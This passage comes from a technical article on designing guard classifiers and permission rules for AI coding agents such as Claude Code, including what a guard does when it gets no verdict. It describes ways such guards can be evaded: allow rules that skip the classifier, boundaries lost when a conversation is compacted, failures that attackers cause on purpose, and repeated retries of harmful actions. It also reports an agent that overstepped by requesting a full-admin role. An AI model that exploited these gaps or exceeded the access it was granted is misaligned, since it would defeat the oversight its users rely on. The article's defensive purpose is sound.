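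Users can also set boundaries in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks matching actions, even ones that it would allow by default, until the user lifts the boundary in a later message. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. The classifier finds the boundary by rereading the conversation at each check, as Anthropic does not store it as a rule. When a conversation grows long, Claude Code compacts it by summarising older messages, and the message that set the boundary may disappear. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule.

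The decision order creates another weakness. If the user has an allow rule for `git push`, a push matches that rule in the first step, and the classifier that would have enforced the message "don't push" never runs. The agent has also read the message and may well comply, but no other component forces it to. A deny rule avoids the problem because Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules.

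By design, it is harder for a user to approve an action in conversation than to set a boundary. "You can force-push" does not authorize a force-push, because the user has to name the branch. An approval also normally covers only one action. If the classifier misjudges the scope of a user's words, these requirements make it more likely to block an action than to allow it.

### Which component should override the other

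Temporal, a company that makes software for running multi-step programs, publishes a recipe called *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, in which fixed rules can override a classifier. A language model labels a user's post as safe, review or block. The rules then check the text for email addresses, phone numbers and banned keywords. A match changes the label to block, and no rule can make a label less strict. In one example, the model labels an advertisement containing an email address as safe, and a rule blocks it. The program keeps the model's reasoning with the final result, so a reviewer can see that the model and the rules disagreed.

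Temporal's reason is that attackers can manipulate a language model through the text it reads, and that models sometimes hallucinate. A pattern that matches email addresses will match an address even if the surrounding text claims it is acceptable. Claude Code reduces the risk of manipulation by leaving the contents of files and web pages out of its own requests to the classifier, but the classifier still has to interpret the remaining messages and commands.

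Rules are also more stable than classifiers when people improve them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On a separate set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but Anthropic reports that it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The update was clearly worthwhile, but adding a deny rule under deny overrides creates no new misses, because the guard still blocks everything it blocked before.

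A flaw in Temporal's recipe is that it runs the rules only after the model has answered. If the call to the model fails permanently, the program stops with an error, even for a post that a rule would have blocked. This is the "deny" and "no verdict" cell of the table, where both methods give a clear answer. Running the rules first would fix this and save a model call. A designer who wants the model's output for the records can still request it after the block.

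The argument for the classifier is that it uses context. Temporal's rule would block a customer who quotes an email address and asks whether it is genuine. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch between the request and the role. A rule that allowed the agent to assign roles would have permitted this, while a rule against assigning roles would also have blocked the access the user wanted.

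Much of the disagreement goes away once the designer considers each direction of override separately.

| Override | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule over the classifier's allow | Manipulating the classifier achieves nothing | Blocks legitimate exceptions |
| Allow rule over the classifier's block | Saves time and avoids false positives | Permits uses that the rule's author did not foresee |
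| Classifier's block over an allow rule | Catches harmful uses of a permitted command | Adds delay and false positives |
| Classifier's allow over a deny rule | Permits legitimate exceptions | One mistake by the classifier cancels the rule |

Letting the classifier override a deny rule is hard to justify, because the rule exists for cases in which the designer doesn't trust the classifier. A prohibition with legitimate exceptions belongs in the classifier's instructions instead, which is where Anthropic puts its prohibition on force-pushing. Whether an allow rule should skip the classifier depends on how narrow the rule is. If its author could list everything it permits, there is little left for the classifier to check.

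The following function uses the types from the earlier Python sketch. It makes deny rules final and lets allow rules skip the classifier:

```python
from collections.abc import Callable

class RuleResult(Enum):
    DENY = "deny"
    ALLOW = "allow"
    NO_MATCH = "no match"

def decide(rule: RuleResult | NoVerdict,
           classify: Callable[[], Result]) -> Result:
    if rule is RuleResult.DENY:
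        return Verdict.BLOCK
    if rule is RuleResult.ALLOW:
        return Verdict.ALLOW
    answer = classify()
    if isinstance(rule, NoVerdict) and answer is not Verdict.BLOCK:
        return rule
    return answer
```

If the rule engine fails, the function still runs the classifier but accepts only a block, because the rule that failed might have been a deny. Deleting the two lines that handle `ALLOW` makes the function apply deny-overrides in all twelve cells.

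### A deny rule should never permit anything

A new deny rule is guaranteed not to weaken the guard only if deny rules do nothing except deny. The most common mistake is probably to treat "no deny rule matched" as permission. For example, a rule that forbids deleting the production database doesn't permit the agent to delete the test database. A request to delete the test database should still go to the classifier or to the default.

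An AWS policy statement can match everything except a list. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains that such a statement has no effect on the listed actions. If a Deny covers everything except reading files, reading is not denied, but it still needs an Allow from somewhere else. An Allow written the same way permits every action that is not on the list. A similar policy, which AWS calls "very dangerous", allows all actions on everything except one storage area for personnel files. Because the policy also allows changing policies, a user who has it could grant themselves access to those files.

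A custom `soft_deny` or `hard_deny` list in Claude Code's classifier settings replaces the built-in list unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. A user who writes a `soft_deny` list only to add one prohibition, and omits that entry, loses the built-in soft denies for force-pushing, production deployments and many other actions. A new `hard_deny` list without the entry removes the built-in rule against data exfiltration. Anthropic documents this behaviour clearly, but it would be safer to add new entries to the built-in list automatically and require an explicit instruction to replace it.

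If deny rules can only restrict, a guard can also accept them from untrusted people. When a user opens a project downloaded from the internet, Claude Code applies the project's deny rules immediately but holds back its allow rules until the user has reviewed them and trusted the folder. At worst, a hostile deny rule can stop the agent from working. Exceptions to deny rules need similar limits. A user can deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env` and exempt `sample.env`, but the exemption affects only rules from the same settings file. A downloaded project therefore can't use an exemption to restore access to a file that the organisation has blocked.

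## Decide whether to allow or block when there is no verdict

Even with a clear precedence order, some actions get no verdict because no rule settles them and the classifier returns nothing usable. The guard still has to allow or block each one. The better choice depends on how many of these actions are harmful and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The decision rule

Let q be the share of harmful inputs among those that get no verdict, H the cost of letting a harmful input through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. A guard that fails open makes a mistake only when the input is harmful, so each failure costs it qH on average. A guard that fails closed makes a mistake only when the input is harmless, which costs (1 − q)B on average. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

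qH > (1 − q)B, or equivalently H/B > (1 − q)/q.

The right-hand side of the second form is the number of harmless inputs for every harmful one among the failures.

If failures are random, the running example's 500 daily calls with no verdict contain an average of 0.5 harmful actions and 499.5 harmless ones, so q is 0.1% and H has to exceed 999 times B to justify failing closed. If a wrong block wastes one minute of a developer's time, a harmful action would have to lose the company more than about 17 hours of work.

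Now suppose attackers can make the classifier fail whenever they like. All 100 harmful actions then arrive without a verdict, alongside the same 499.5 harmless ones. The threshold drops to about 5, so failing closed is justified if a harmful action would waste more than five minutes of work.

| Share of harmful actions that get no verdict | Harmful failures a day | Harmless failures a day | q | Fail closed if H exceeds |
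|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (random failures) | 0.5 | 499.5 | 0.1% | 999 × B |
| 5% | 5 | 499.5 | 1.0% | 100 × B |
| 25% | 25 | 499.5 | 4.8% | 20 × B |
| 100% | 100 | 499.5 | 16.7% | 5 × B |

This classifier is worth running only if H is at least 4.8 times B, because when it works, it stops about 83 harmful actions a day and wrongly blocks about 398 harmless ones. That ratio is almost the same as the threshold in the last row, so a company that considers the classifier worthwhile should nearly always fail closed if attackers can cause failures at will. If failures are random, the same company could sensibly fail open at any ratio up to 999.

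### Estimate q from the failures themselves

In the rule, q is the share of harmful inputs among the failures. Most companies have at least a rough idea of the base rate, but that describes all traffic and can be a poor estimate of q. In the last row of the table, q is more than 160 times the base rate.

To measure q, a company can keep the inputs that got no verdict, run the classifier on them once it recovers, and have people label a sample. The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 500 of these inputs and find nothing harmful, q could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which puts the threshold at about 166 instead of 999.

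It also makes sense to estimate q separately for each cause of failure. Suppose that 20 of the 500 daily failures are refusals by another company's safety filter, and that 5 of those 20 inputs are harmful. For refusals, q is 25% and the threshold is 3, while for timeouts the threshold may still be in the hundreds. The guard could reasonably block after a refusal and allow after a timeout, which the policy table in the earlier Python sketch permits.

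A measured q depends on the policy in force at the time, and more data won't fix this. While a guard fails closed, attackers gain little by making the classifier fail, so few of the failures are harmful. If the company sees the low q and switches to failing open, attackers have a reason to cause failures, and the measured q no longer applies. For any guard that faces deliberate attackers, the designer should also consider what q would become if the attackers knew the policy.

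### Certificate checks that an attacker could switch off

Web browsers used a check of this kind for more than a decade. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that ties its encryption key to its domain name. If someone steals the key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke the certificate before it expires. To find out whether a certificate had been revoked, browsers asked the issuer's server, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

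When a browser gets no answer to a certificate revocation check, it can fail closed by rejecting the certificate or fail open by accepting it. Engineers call these hard-fail and soft-fail. According to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), every browser used soft-fail.

They had good reasons. Hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests log in on a secure page while blocking all other traffic, including the query to the issuer, so a strict browser couldn't have opened the login page. Issuers' servers also went down sometimes. Mozilla's *Introducing CRLite* (2020) reported that, even after years of improvement, over 7% of OCSP checks timed out among Firefox beta users, who tend to have better connections than most.

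To use a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. An attacker who can do that can usually block the OCSP query too. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because they worked 99% of the time but failed during attacks.

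Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* describes a version of Firefox that ignored the revocation check if no valid answer came within two seconds, but showed an error page if the server replied "unknown" or "try later". This was stricter than plain soft-fail, but an attacker could still get around it by blocking the reply.

Logins at hotels are far more common than attacks with stolen keys, so q was probably tiny across all failed checks. Under the decision rule, soft-fail may well have been the better choice, but only because hard-fail would have broken so many connections. The check still stopped almost none of the attacks it existed to stop. A successful query also took about 300 milliseconds at the median in 2012 and revealed to the issuer which site the user was visiting. When both policies are this poor, the designer should change the check.

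Browser makers moved revocation information onto the user's machine in advance. Chrome stopped making live checks by default and began to receive a list of revoked certificates through its update system. An attacker needs to block a live check only during the attack, but has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation. According to Chromium's *CRLSets*, Chrome still generally makes no live checks, though a company can turn on OCSP for its own machines.

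Chrome's list includes only about 35,000 of some four million revocations, or roughly 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Since version 137, Firefox on desktop computers has kept a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs. It updates the list every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day. Mozilla announced that, with this list in place, version 142 would stop making OCSP queries for domain-validated certificates, the ordinary kind for which the issuer checks only control of the domain.

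The live service is disappearing as well. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, switched off its OCSP servers on 6 August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons. At their peak earlier that year, they handled about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) still lists Firefox among the browsers that use OCSP, but its test only checked whether the browser refused a revoked certificate, and Firefox would also pass by using its local list.

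Failing open is sometimes tolerable, as with signed software that arrives by email. ImperialViolet points out that a soft-fail check still catches many attacks in this case, because someone who can email a victim usually can't block the victim's connection to the issuer. The designer of any guard can ask whether someone in a position to attack could also disable the check.

The other exception is must-staple, which let a website opt in to hard-fail. The site's server fetched a recent signed statement from the issuer and sent it with the certificate. A marker in the certificate required the browser to reject the connection if the statement was missing, so removing the statement no longer helped an attacker. The site's operator accepted the risk of outages and was also best placed to prevent them.

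### Failing closed lets attackers deny service

If every browser had used hard-fail, anyone who could knock out an issuer's OCSP servers could have taken down many websites without attacking them directly. According to ImperialViolet, attackers would probably have noticed this, and the issuers probably couldn't have afforded to defend themselves. The servers were also quite concentrated. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that Akamai alone delivered 62% of all revocation responses.

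A guard that fails closed has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Attackers who can only cause failures on their own requests gain nothing, because the guard blocks those requests. But when many users share one classifier, one client can overload it and cause the guard to block other users' actions. In the running example, the company's agents send slightly more than one call a second on average. If the classifier can handle five a second and one client starts sending ten, more than half of all calls time out, and the guard blocks more than half of everyone's undecided actions.

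A guard that fails open does no better under the same flood, since more than half of the actions go ahead unchecked. Defences that reduce the number of failures are therefore worth having under either policy, and they have the further advantage of making the choice between the policies matter less. Three are common:

- **Size limits** cap the work that a single input can cause. The guard has to block an input that exceeds the limit, or ask the sender to split it, because waving it through would turn the limit into a way around the classifier.
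- **Per-client quotas** cap the number of calls from each user or agent. When one client exceeds its quota, the guard turns away that client's calls and the others continue as normal. Quotas work badly if an attacker can easily open more accounts.
- **Isolated capacity** reserves separate machines or processes for different customers or kinds of traffic, so that a flood in one place can't cause timeouts in another. The price is that some of this capacity sits idle.

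None of these helps if the guard's own configuration causes the overload. Rule engines are usually fast, but they can cause one too. Styra's *fail open mitigation*, a troubleshooting guide for the Open Policy Agent rule engine, warns that badly written policies can use so much processor time that the answer misses its deadline. For slow policies, it recommends going back to a version known to work, then looking for rules that loop over very large data sets.

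### What raises or lowers the two costs

H and B are hard to quantify, but a designer usually needs only their rough ratio, and it is often clear what would raise or lower it.

Reversibility probably matters most. A developer can undo a bad edit to a file under version control in seconds, but nobody can recall a password after an agent has posted it on a public site. H can differ by a factor of thousands between two actions by the same agent, so a single failure policy for all actions is crude. The guard can have one entry per type of action, just as it has one per cause of failure.

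Later checks lower H. Suppose a harmful code change does 2,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, but a reviewer who reads every change before release catches 80% of the harmful ones. The expected harm from letting one past the guard falls to 400 times B, ignoring the reviewer's time. If failures are random and the threshold is 999, the guard should fail closed without the reviewer and fail open with one. This works only if the later check is independent, because an outage removes both checks if the reviewer relies on the same classifier.

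B depends on what happens after a block. A wrong block delays the work by a few seconds if the agent can wait and ask again, but by a night if the agent gives up on an overnight job and nobody notices until morning.

B also depends on how the failures are distributed over time. When 0.5% of calls fail at random, each agent occasionally loses an action, and most agents recover easily. But the same 0.5% could come as a single 7.2-minute outage each day in which every call fails. About 500 actions are blocked either way, but in an outage all the agents stop together and retrying doesn't help. Over a year, 0.5% amounts to nearly two days. A company might lose a product launch if those failures all came in one stretch, though it would hardly notice them if they were scattered.

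A long outage can also raise q. At the start of an outage that nobody caused deliberately, q is close to the base rate. The longer a guard that fails open runs without its classifier, the more likely someone is to notice and exploit the gap. A designer could therefore defend failing open for the first few minutes and failing closed after that, although B also rises during the outage, which may favor staying open.

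### PolicyGuard and the argument for blocking on every error

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a guard that blocks whenever anything goes wrong. It reads what developers type into a coding agent and tries to stop passwords, personal data and confidential business information from reaching the agent's model. The guard's classifier is a language model with a plain-English policy of about a hundred lines. PolicyGuard blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an error or output that the program can't parse, or gives a decision that isn't on the list of valid decisions.

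Their reason is that a missed secret is exposed irreversibly, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". This shows that H is larger than B, but that alone justifies failing closed only if at least half of the failed prompts contain something sensitive. About 40% of the prompts in the test set did, but Park and colleagues generated them artificially, and real developers surely paste in secrets far less often.

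Still, their conclusion holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions. Suppose that only one failed prompt in a thousand contains a secret, and that a developer loses 30 seconds resending each wrongly blocked prompt. Failing closed then saves time overall if a leaked secret takes more than about eight hours of work to deal with. Replacing a live password, finding every system that uses it, and checking whether anyone has misused it could easily take longer. Failures may also be less random than this assumes, because a prompt with a whole configuration file pasted into it is both slower to process and more likely to contain a password.

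This policy blocks many more harmless prompts when the classifier fails often. In a test with 927 prompts, PolicyGuard wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. About 10% of the classifier's replies were not valid JSON, the format the program expected, but a second, more lenient parser recovered the decisions from them. If PolicyGuard had blocked every prompt that got a malformed reply, and these were spread evenly, it would have blocked nearly 13% of the harmless prompts. Two of the other models that Park and colleagues tried, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, returned valid JSON every time. A team that wants to fail closed should probably fix its output format first, so that it blocks fewer prompts just because a reply was malformed.

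### The argument for letting traffic through

A guard that fails closed limits the availability of everything behind it. If the classifier returns a verdict 99.5% of the time, actions that need its approval can succeed at most 99.5% of the time, however reliable the rest of the system is. Azure's content filter avoids this limit by returning unfiltered replies when it is down.

The problem gets worse when the system needs the guard's approval to repair itself. Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines, lets administrators add checks called admission webhooks. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that these checks receive requests to create, change or delete something before the cluster acts on them. An engineering post from Cisco warns that if a webhook also covers the cluster's own core components, a single failed request can keep them from starting,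 and the fault can spread until the whole cluster is down. If the webhook runs on that cluster, it may not be able to restart either, because the components that would restart it need its approval.

Cisco advises exempting the part of the cluster that contains those components, unless there is a very good reason not to. Everything else can still fail closed, which is better than failing open everywhere. The same approach applies to other guards. Before choosing to fail closed, a designer should list the actions people would need to take to repair the guard and make sure that none of them depend on it. The exemption has to be narrow because an attacker who can act inside the exempt area avoids the check altogether.

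The availability argument amounts to the claim that B in the decision rule is very large. It is strongest where many people depend on one guard, failures are outages, and other checks would catch most of the harm. It doesn't account for q, so it is weak wherever an attacker can cause the failure.

### When blocking is not the safe state

Stopping an agent can itself be dangerous. In those cases, the rule so far wrongly assumes that blocking a harmful action does no damage and that blocking a harmless one does only modest damage. For example, if an agent shuts down a payment service to update it and then gets no verdict on the command to restart it, blocking that command leaves the service down.

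The problem is more obvious with robots, because an arm that stops while gripping someone keeps gripping. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a guard for robots that take their plans from a language model. A human operator signs a mission that specifies the permitted actions, objects and places, and ordinary software checks every planned action against it. A separate gate checks whether the action is physically safe.

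AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions. It rejects them if the mission has expired, a field is missing, the information about the robot's state is outdated, or the checking code crashes. To give the robot a safe option when the guard can't approve the next step of the mission, the design also allows a small set of emergency actions that the operator approves in advance. These include stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, and calling for human help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when the robot may use them.

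Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that if the checking program crashes, the robot's controller must not fall back on executing the language model's plan directly. They recommend making the check a mandatory part of the path to the motors, so that no ordinary command can get through without it.

Emergency actions need tight conditions because attackers can try to trigger them. A false warning can keep a robot standing still even when no component has failed. In an early version of one test, the mission allowed the robot to return to base but did not require its battery to be low, so the guard wrongly accepted a return. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition. In their main result, the guard rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models produced. The guard was working during those attacks, so the result does not show how the emergency set would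 perform in a real failure. The researchers also acknowledge that the design does not prevent attackers from overloading the guard.

The same idea works for software agents. A company could write narrow allow rules for actions that restore a known state, such as restarting a service the agent stopped or undoing a half-finished database change. These rules would run before the classifier, so the actions would stay available when the classifier is down.

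Sometimes no safe action is available even though every component works. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attached a rule engine to a trained driving model. Five rules, covering obstacles, speed, red lights, pedestrians and sharp turns, set limits on throttle, braking and steering. If a command is outside these limits, the guard replaces it with the closest one inside them before it reaches the car. In one case the model planned a route into the oncoming lane and no permitted way forward remained, so the guard stopped the car. The car ran out of time on that route but did not crash.

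Simulated drives through unfamiliar scenes show what this caution costs:

| Result on unfamiliar routes | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with pedestrians | 6.3% of routes | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |

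Timeouts also rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The last two rows differ so much because they weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. The driving score penalises a collision and a stalled route similarly, which amounts to setting H close to B. By that measure, the guard hardly helped. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a crash as different kinds of outcome, which seems right for driving. A team that judges its guard by a single combined score should check what ratio of H to B the score implies.

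Stopping is a reasonable last resort in a simulator, where the worst consequence is a timeout. On a real road, a car stopped partway into the oncoming lane may be in more danger than one that keeps moving slowly out of it. The guard has some gentler responses. When it is unclear whether a traffic light is red, the guard gradually limits the car's speed instead of braking hard. When a confirmed obstacle briefly vanishes from the sensors, the guard continues to account for it for a short time. But if the sensors never detect a pedestrian, the rules receive no signal that anything is missing, and the guard treats the road as clear.

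## Choose a fallback between allowing and blocking

A guard that gets no verdict can try another way to get one before it allows or blocks the action. The failure policy then applies to fewer actions. The table lists six fallbacks in roughly the order a designer would try them.

| Fallback | Main cost | When it fails along with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Retry within a deadline | A few seconds of delay | The outage outlasts the deadline, or the input itself causes the failure |
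| Use the last working configuration | Misses recent threats | The fault lies somewhere other than the configuration |
| Call a second classifier | Another model to run and test | Both depend on the same provider or network |
| Run on rules alone, with fewer permissions | Most undecided actions stop | The rules run in the process that crashed |
| Hold the item | Delay until the classifier recovers | The classifier fails on that input every time |
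| Ask a person | Time and attention | An outage produces hundreds of requests at once |

Some engineers distrust fallbacks. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why the company almost never switches to a different mechanism when the main one fails. Fallback code rarely runs, so it is hard to test, and a bug in it can go unnoticed for years. Around 2001, Amazon's web servers read shipping speeds from a local cache and queried the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until the caches all failed at around the same time and the servers' queries locked up the database. That took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, the site would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

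When a system can't do without a fallback, Amazon runs the fallback as often as possible in normal service. A guard always has at least one, because it must still allow or block when it gives up on an answer. But the 2001 outage is a good reason to have few fallbacks and to use each one regularly.

### Retry within a deadline

A retry works well against brief, random failures. If the running example's 500 failed calls a day are independent of each other, retrying each one once leaves two or three failures a day. A retry does little in a seven-minute outage, when the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

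The guard needs a time limit for each attempt and another for all attempts together, because the agent is waiting. For a single attempt, Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the limit at the response time that 99.9% of calls meet. One Amazon system had timeouts just after software updates because its limit of about 20 milliseconds also covered setting up a new secure connection.

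Retries add load, which makes a failure worse if overload caused it. Amazon describes a chain of five services that each make three attempts, which multiplies the load on the database at the end by 243. If an agent, its guard and the guard's network library each try three times, one action can produce 27 calls to an overloaded classifier. Amazon advises retrying in one layer only, waiting longer after each failure, and adding a random delay so that clients don't all retry at once.

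Whether to retry depends on why the classifier failed. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's error messages, retrying usually works when the software can't parse the classifier's reply. If another safety filter refused the classifier's request, retrying won't help, because the conversation still contains the text that triggered the filter.

Only a missing verdict justifies a retry. If the code also retries after a block and accepts the first "allow" it gets, a harmful action has several chances to be allowed.

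### Use the last working configuration

When a guard can't read a new configuration or model, it can fail stale, which means it keeps using the last one known to work. Cloudflare made this a general policy after two outages, one caused by a bad feature file in November 2025 and the other on 5 December. The December outage happened when Cloudflare made an urgent change to protect customers from a newly found flaw in React, a web framework. The change cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

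Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (May 2026) describes the new order of responses. A system uses its last known good configuration if it can. Otherwise, it fails open or closed. Engineers reviewed each failure case and chose between the two based on whether reduced service is better than none. They set the bot classifier to fail open. If it receives another file it can't read, it keeps using the old one, and if the old one is missing, it lets the traffic through.

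Failing open seems right for this classifier. A few hours of extra bot traffic would harm most websites far less than going offline, and the failures Cloudflare had in mind come from its own updates, so attackers can't easily time them. A site that relies on bot scores to stop password guessing might reasonably prefer to fail closed.

Failing stale becomes riskier as the configuration ages, since a day-old copy of Cloudflare's feature file could miss a day's worth of new bots. A guard should therefore set an expiry time, after which it treats the old copy as missing. Amazon similarly sends its cloud servers their credentials in advance, and these stay valid for many hours, so a short disruption in delivery has no effect.

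Failing stale doesn't help if the classifier's server is down, or if a new machine starts up without an old copy. It also doesn't help if the guard can read a file but the contents are wrong, because no error occurs. For this problem, Cloudflare built a tool called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the effects, and automatically reverses a bad change. The company expects that the November change would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. However, gradual release also delays protection against new attacks.

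### Call a second classifier

A second copy of the same model on other machines can take over if a server crashes, but it will also fail on any input that is too long for the first copy. A different model from another provider protects against more kinds of failure, but the company then has to send its data to that provider as well, test the second model and keep its instructions up to date.

After a timeout, the guard relies on the second classifier's verdict alone, so it is only as accurate as that classifier on those inputs. Teams often choose a smaller, cheaper model as the backup, and its error rates apply throughout an outage. The backup also needs enough capacity for all the traffic, or it will fail as Amazon's database did. Sending it a share of ordinary traffic every day tests both its accuracy and capacity.

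If the first classifier did answer but with low confidence, the second can check its answer, but this helps less than it seems because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

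More recent tests in specialised fields had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult medical cases, and all seven failed on the same 11.

These studies did not test guards. Two guard classifiers that wrongly allow the same action agree by definition, so the useful measure is how often both miss the same harmful action. If each misses 17% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both miss about 2.9%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, both miss 8.5%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the reliability of redundant parts depends on how often they fail together, and that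 an attacker who targets a property they share can defeat them all with the effort needed to defeat one. A team can measure this overlap by running both classifiers on the same set of harmful examples.

Claude Code has a backup of this kind. Its classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. If that model is unavailable from the user's provider or barred by company policy, the classifier usually runs on the session's own model instead, according to Anthropic's documentation. The model that proposed an action then also judges it. Claude Code leaves the agent's explanations out of the classifier's input, so the model can't reread its own justification, but it may well repeat the misunderstanding that produced the action.

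### Run on rules alone, with fewer permissions

If no classifier is available, the guard can still apply its deny rules and narrow allow rules, and block everything it would normally send to the classifier. An agent can then keep reading files and editing code in its project, but it can't run an unfamiliar command. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a similar arrangement. When Google Search is overloaded, it searches a smaller part of its index and turns off some features to keep the main results good. Google also loads its search clusters beyond their rated capacity to check that this works.

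A classifier outage disrupts work less when the rules cover more of it. A short outage would barely affect agents that mostly read and edit. The rules also have to run in a separate process from the classifier, because a crash in a shared process would stop both.

Restricted modes can accidentally grant more permissions than they remove. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode runs read-only actions and anything the user's allow rules cover, and denies whatever would normally need a prompt. But switching to it from auto mode during a classifier outage restores the broad allow rules that auto mode had suspended. If the user has an allow rule for Python, the agent can then use Python freely while no classifier is checking it. A designer should write a separate, shorter list of allow rules for this situation.

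### Hold the item

Holding an item postpones the decision until the classifier recovers. This suits messages better than agent actions. A mail server can defer a message so that the sender retries later, and few people notice a ten-minute delay, but an agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

After a short outage, the classifier can clear the backlog quickly. If 500 actions are waiting, slightly more than one new action arrives each second, and the classifier can handle five a second, it catches up in about two minutes. After a long outage, much of the queue may no longer be worth processing.

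The guard should check a held action again immediately before it runs, because circumstances may have changed. For example, deleting a branch may have been harmless when the action was first checked, but a colleague may have added work to the branch since then. Similarly, if a hook alters a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the command because the verdict applied to the old text.

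Some inputs make the classifier fail every time, so they would stay in the queue forever. Each item therefore needs a maximum waiting time and a final decision to allow or block.

### What Claude Code does without a verdict

Claude Code uses several of these fallbacks. In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews the agent's actions as part of the ordinary requests to the model. If the server doesn't review a session at all, for instance because a company's network gateway strips out the review request, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier. If the server is reviewing the session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it.

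This denial differs from a block in the information that the agent and the user receive. After a block, the agent receives the reason, and the user gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of recently blocked actions. When the server returns no verdict, the agent is told that the check failed and whether one retry might help. Claude Code sometimes delays the denial so that the next attempt doesn't come immediately. If a separate safety filter refused the classifier's request, the agent is told that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that it should move on to other work. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.225, the agent got the same message for such a refusal as for a block, with no indication that the action itself might be fine.

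After ten responses in a row with no verdict from the server, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn. The user sees a warning and can restart the count by sending another message. A run without a user ends with an error. Versions before 2.1.280 had no such limit, so an agent could keep asking for permission throughout an outage.

In two situations, Claude Code doesn't simply deny. The first is when a conversation is too long for the classifier request and Claude Code can't shorten it, so it asks the user, if there is one. The second is when the classifier is unavailable to review the work of a subagent, a helper agent that the main agent starts. The classifier normally reviews this work before the main agent reads the subagent's report, but in this case the main agent receives the report anyway, with a note to verify the work. Failing open with a warning is defensible here because the guard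 still checks the main agent's later actions.

### Switching to human prompts after repeated blocks

A working classifier can also stop an agent by blocking repeatedly. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and prompts the user instead. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either threshold, and refusals by a separate safety filter don't count towards them.

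Repeated blocks can mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, or that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. In its March 2026 account, Anthropic described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pursuing a result the user wouldn't want. Its November documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context. A user who knows the project can often tell which explanation is right.

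Anthropic also changed how Claude Code handles unattended runs. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either threshold. According to the November documentation, the agent doesn't run a blocked action but keeps working, no matter how many actions are blocked. However, an unattended run can end because the server's check is broken.

The new behaviour saves overnight jobs that a few false positives would otherwise end, but it also lets an agent try many versions of the same harmful action. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of ten would succeed 84% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts resemble each other. The March rule would have ended the run after the third block in a row. A team that leaves agents unattended on important systems should probably count the blocks itself and end the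 run at some limit.

### How well people catch dangerous commands

Many designs fall back on a person, on the assumption that people are slow but reliable. Anthropic tested that assumption for the August 2026 announcement that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

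The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

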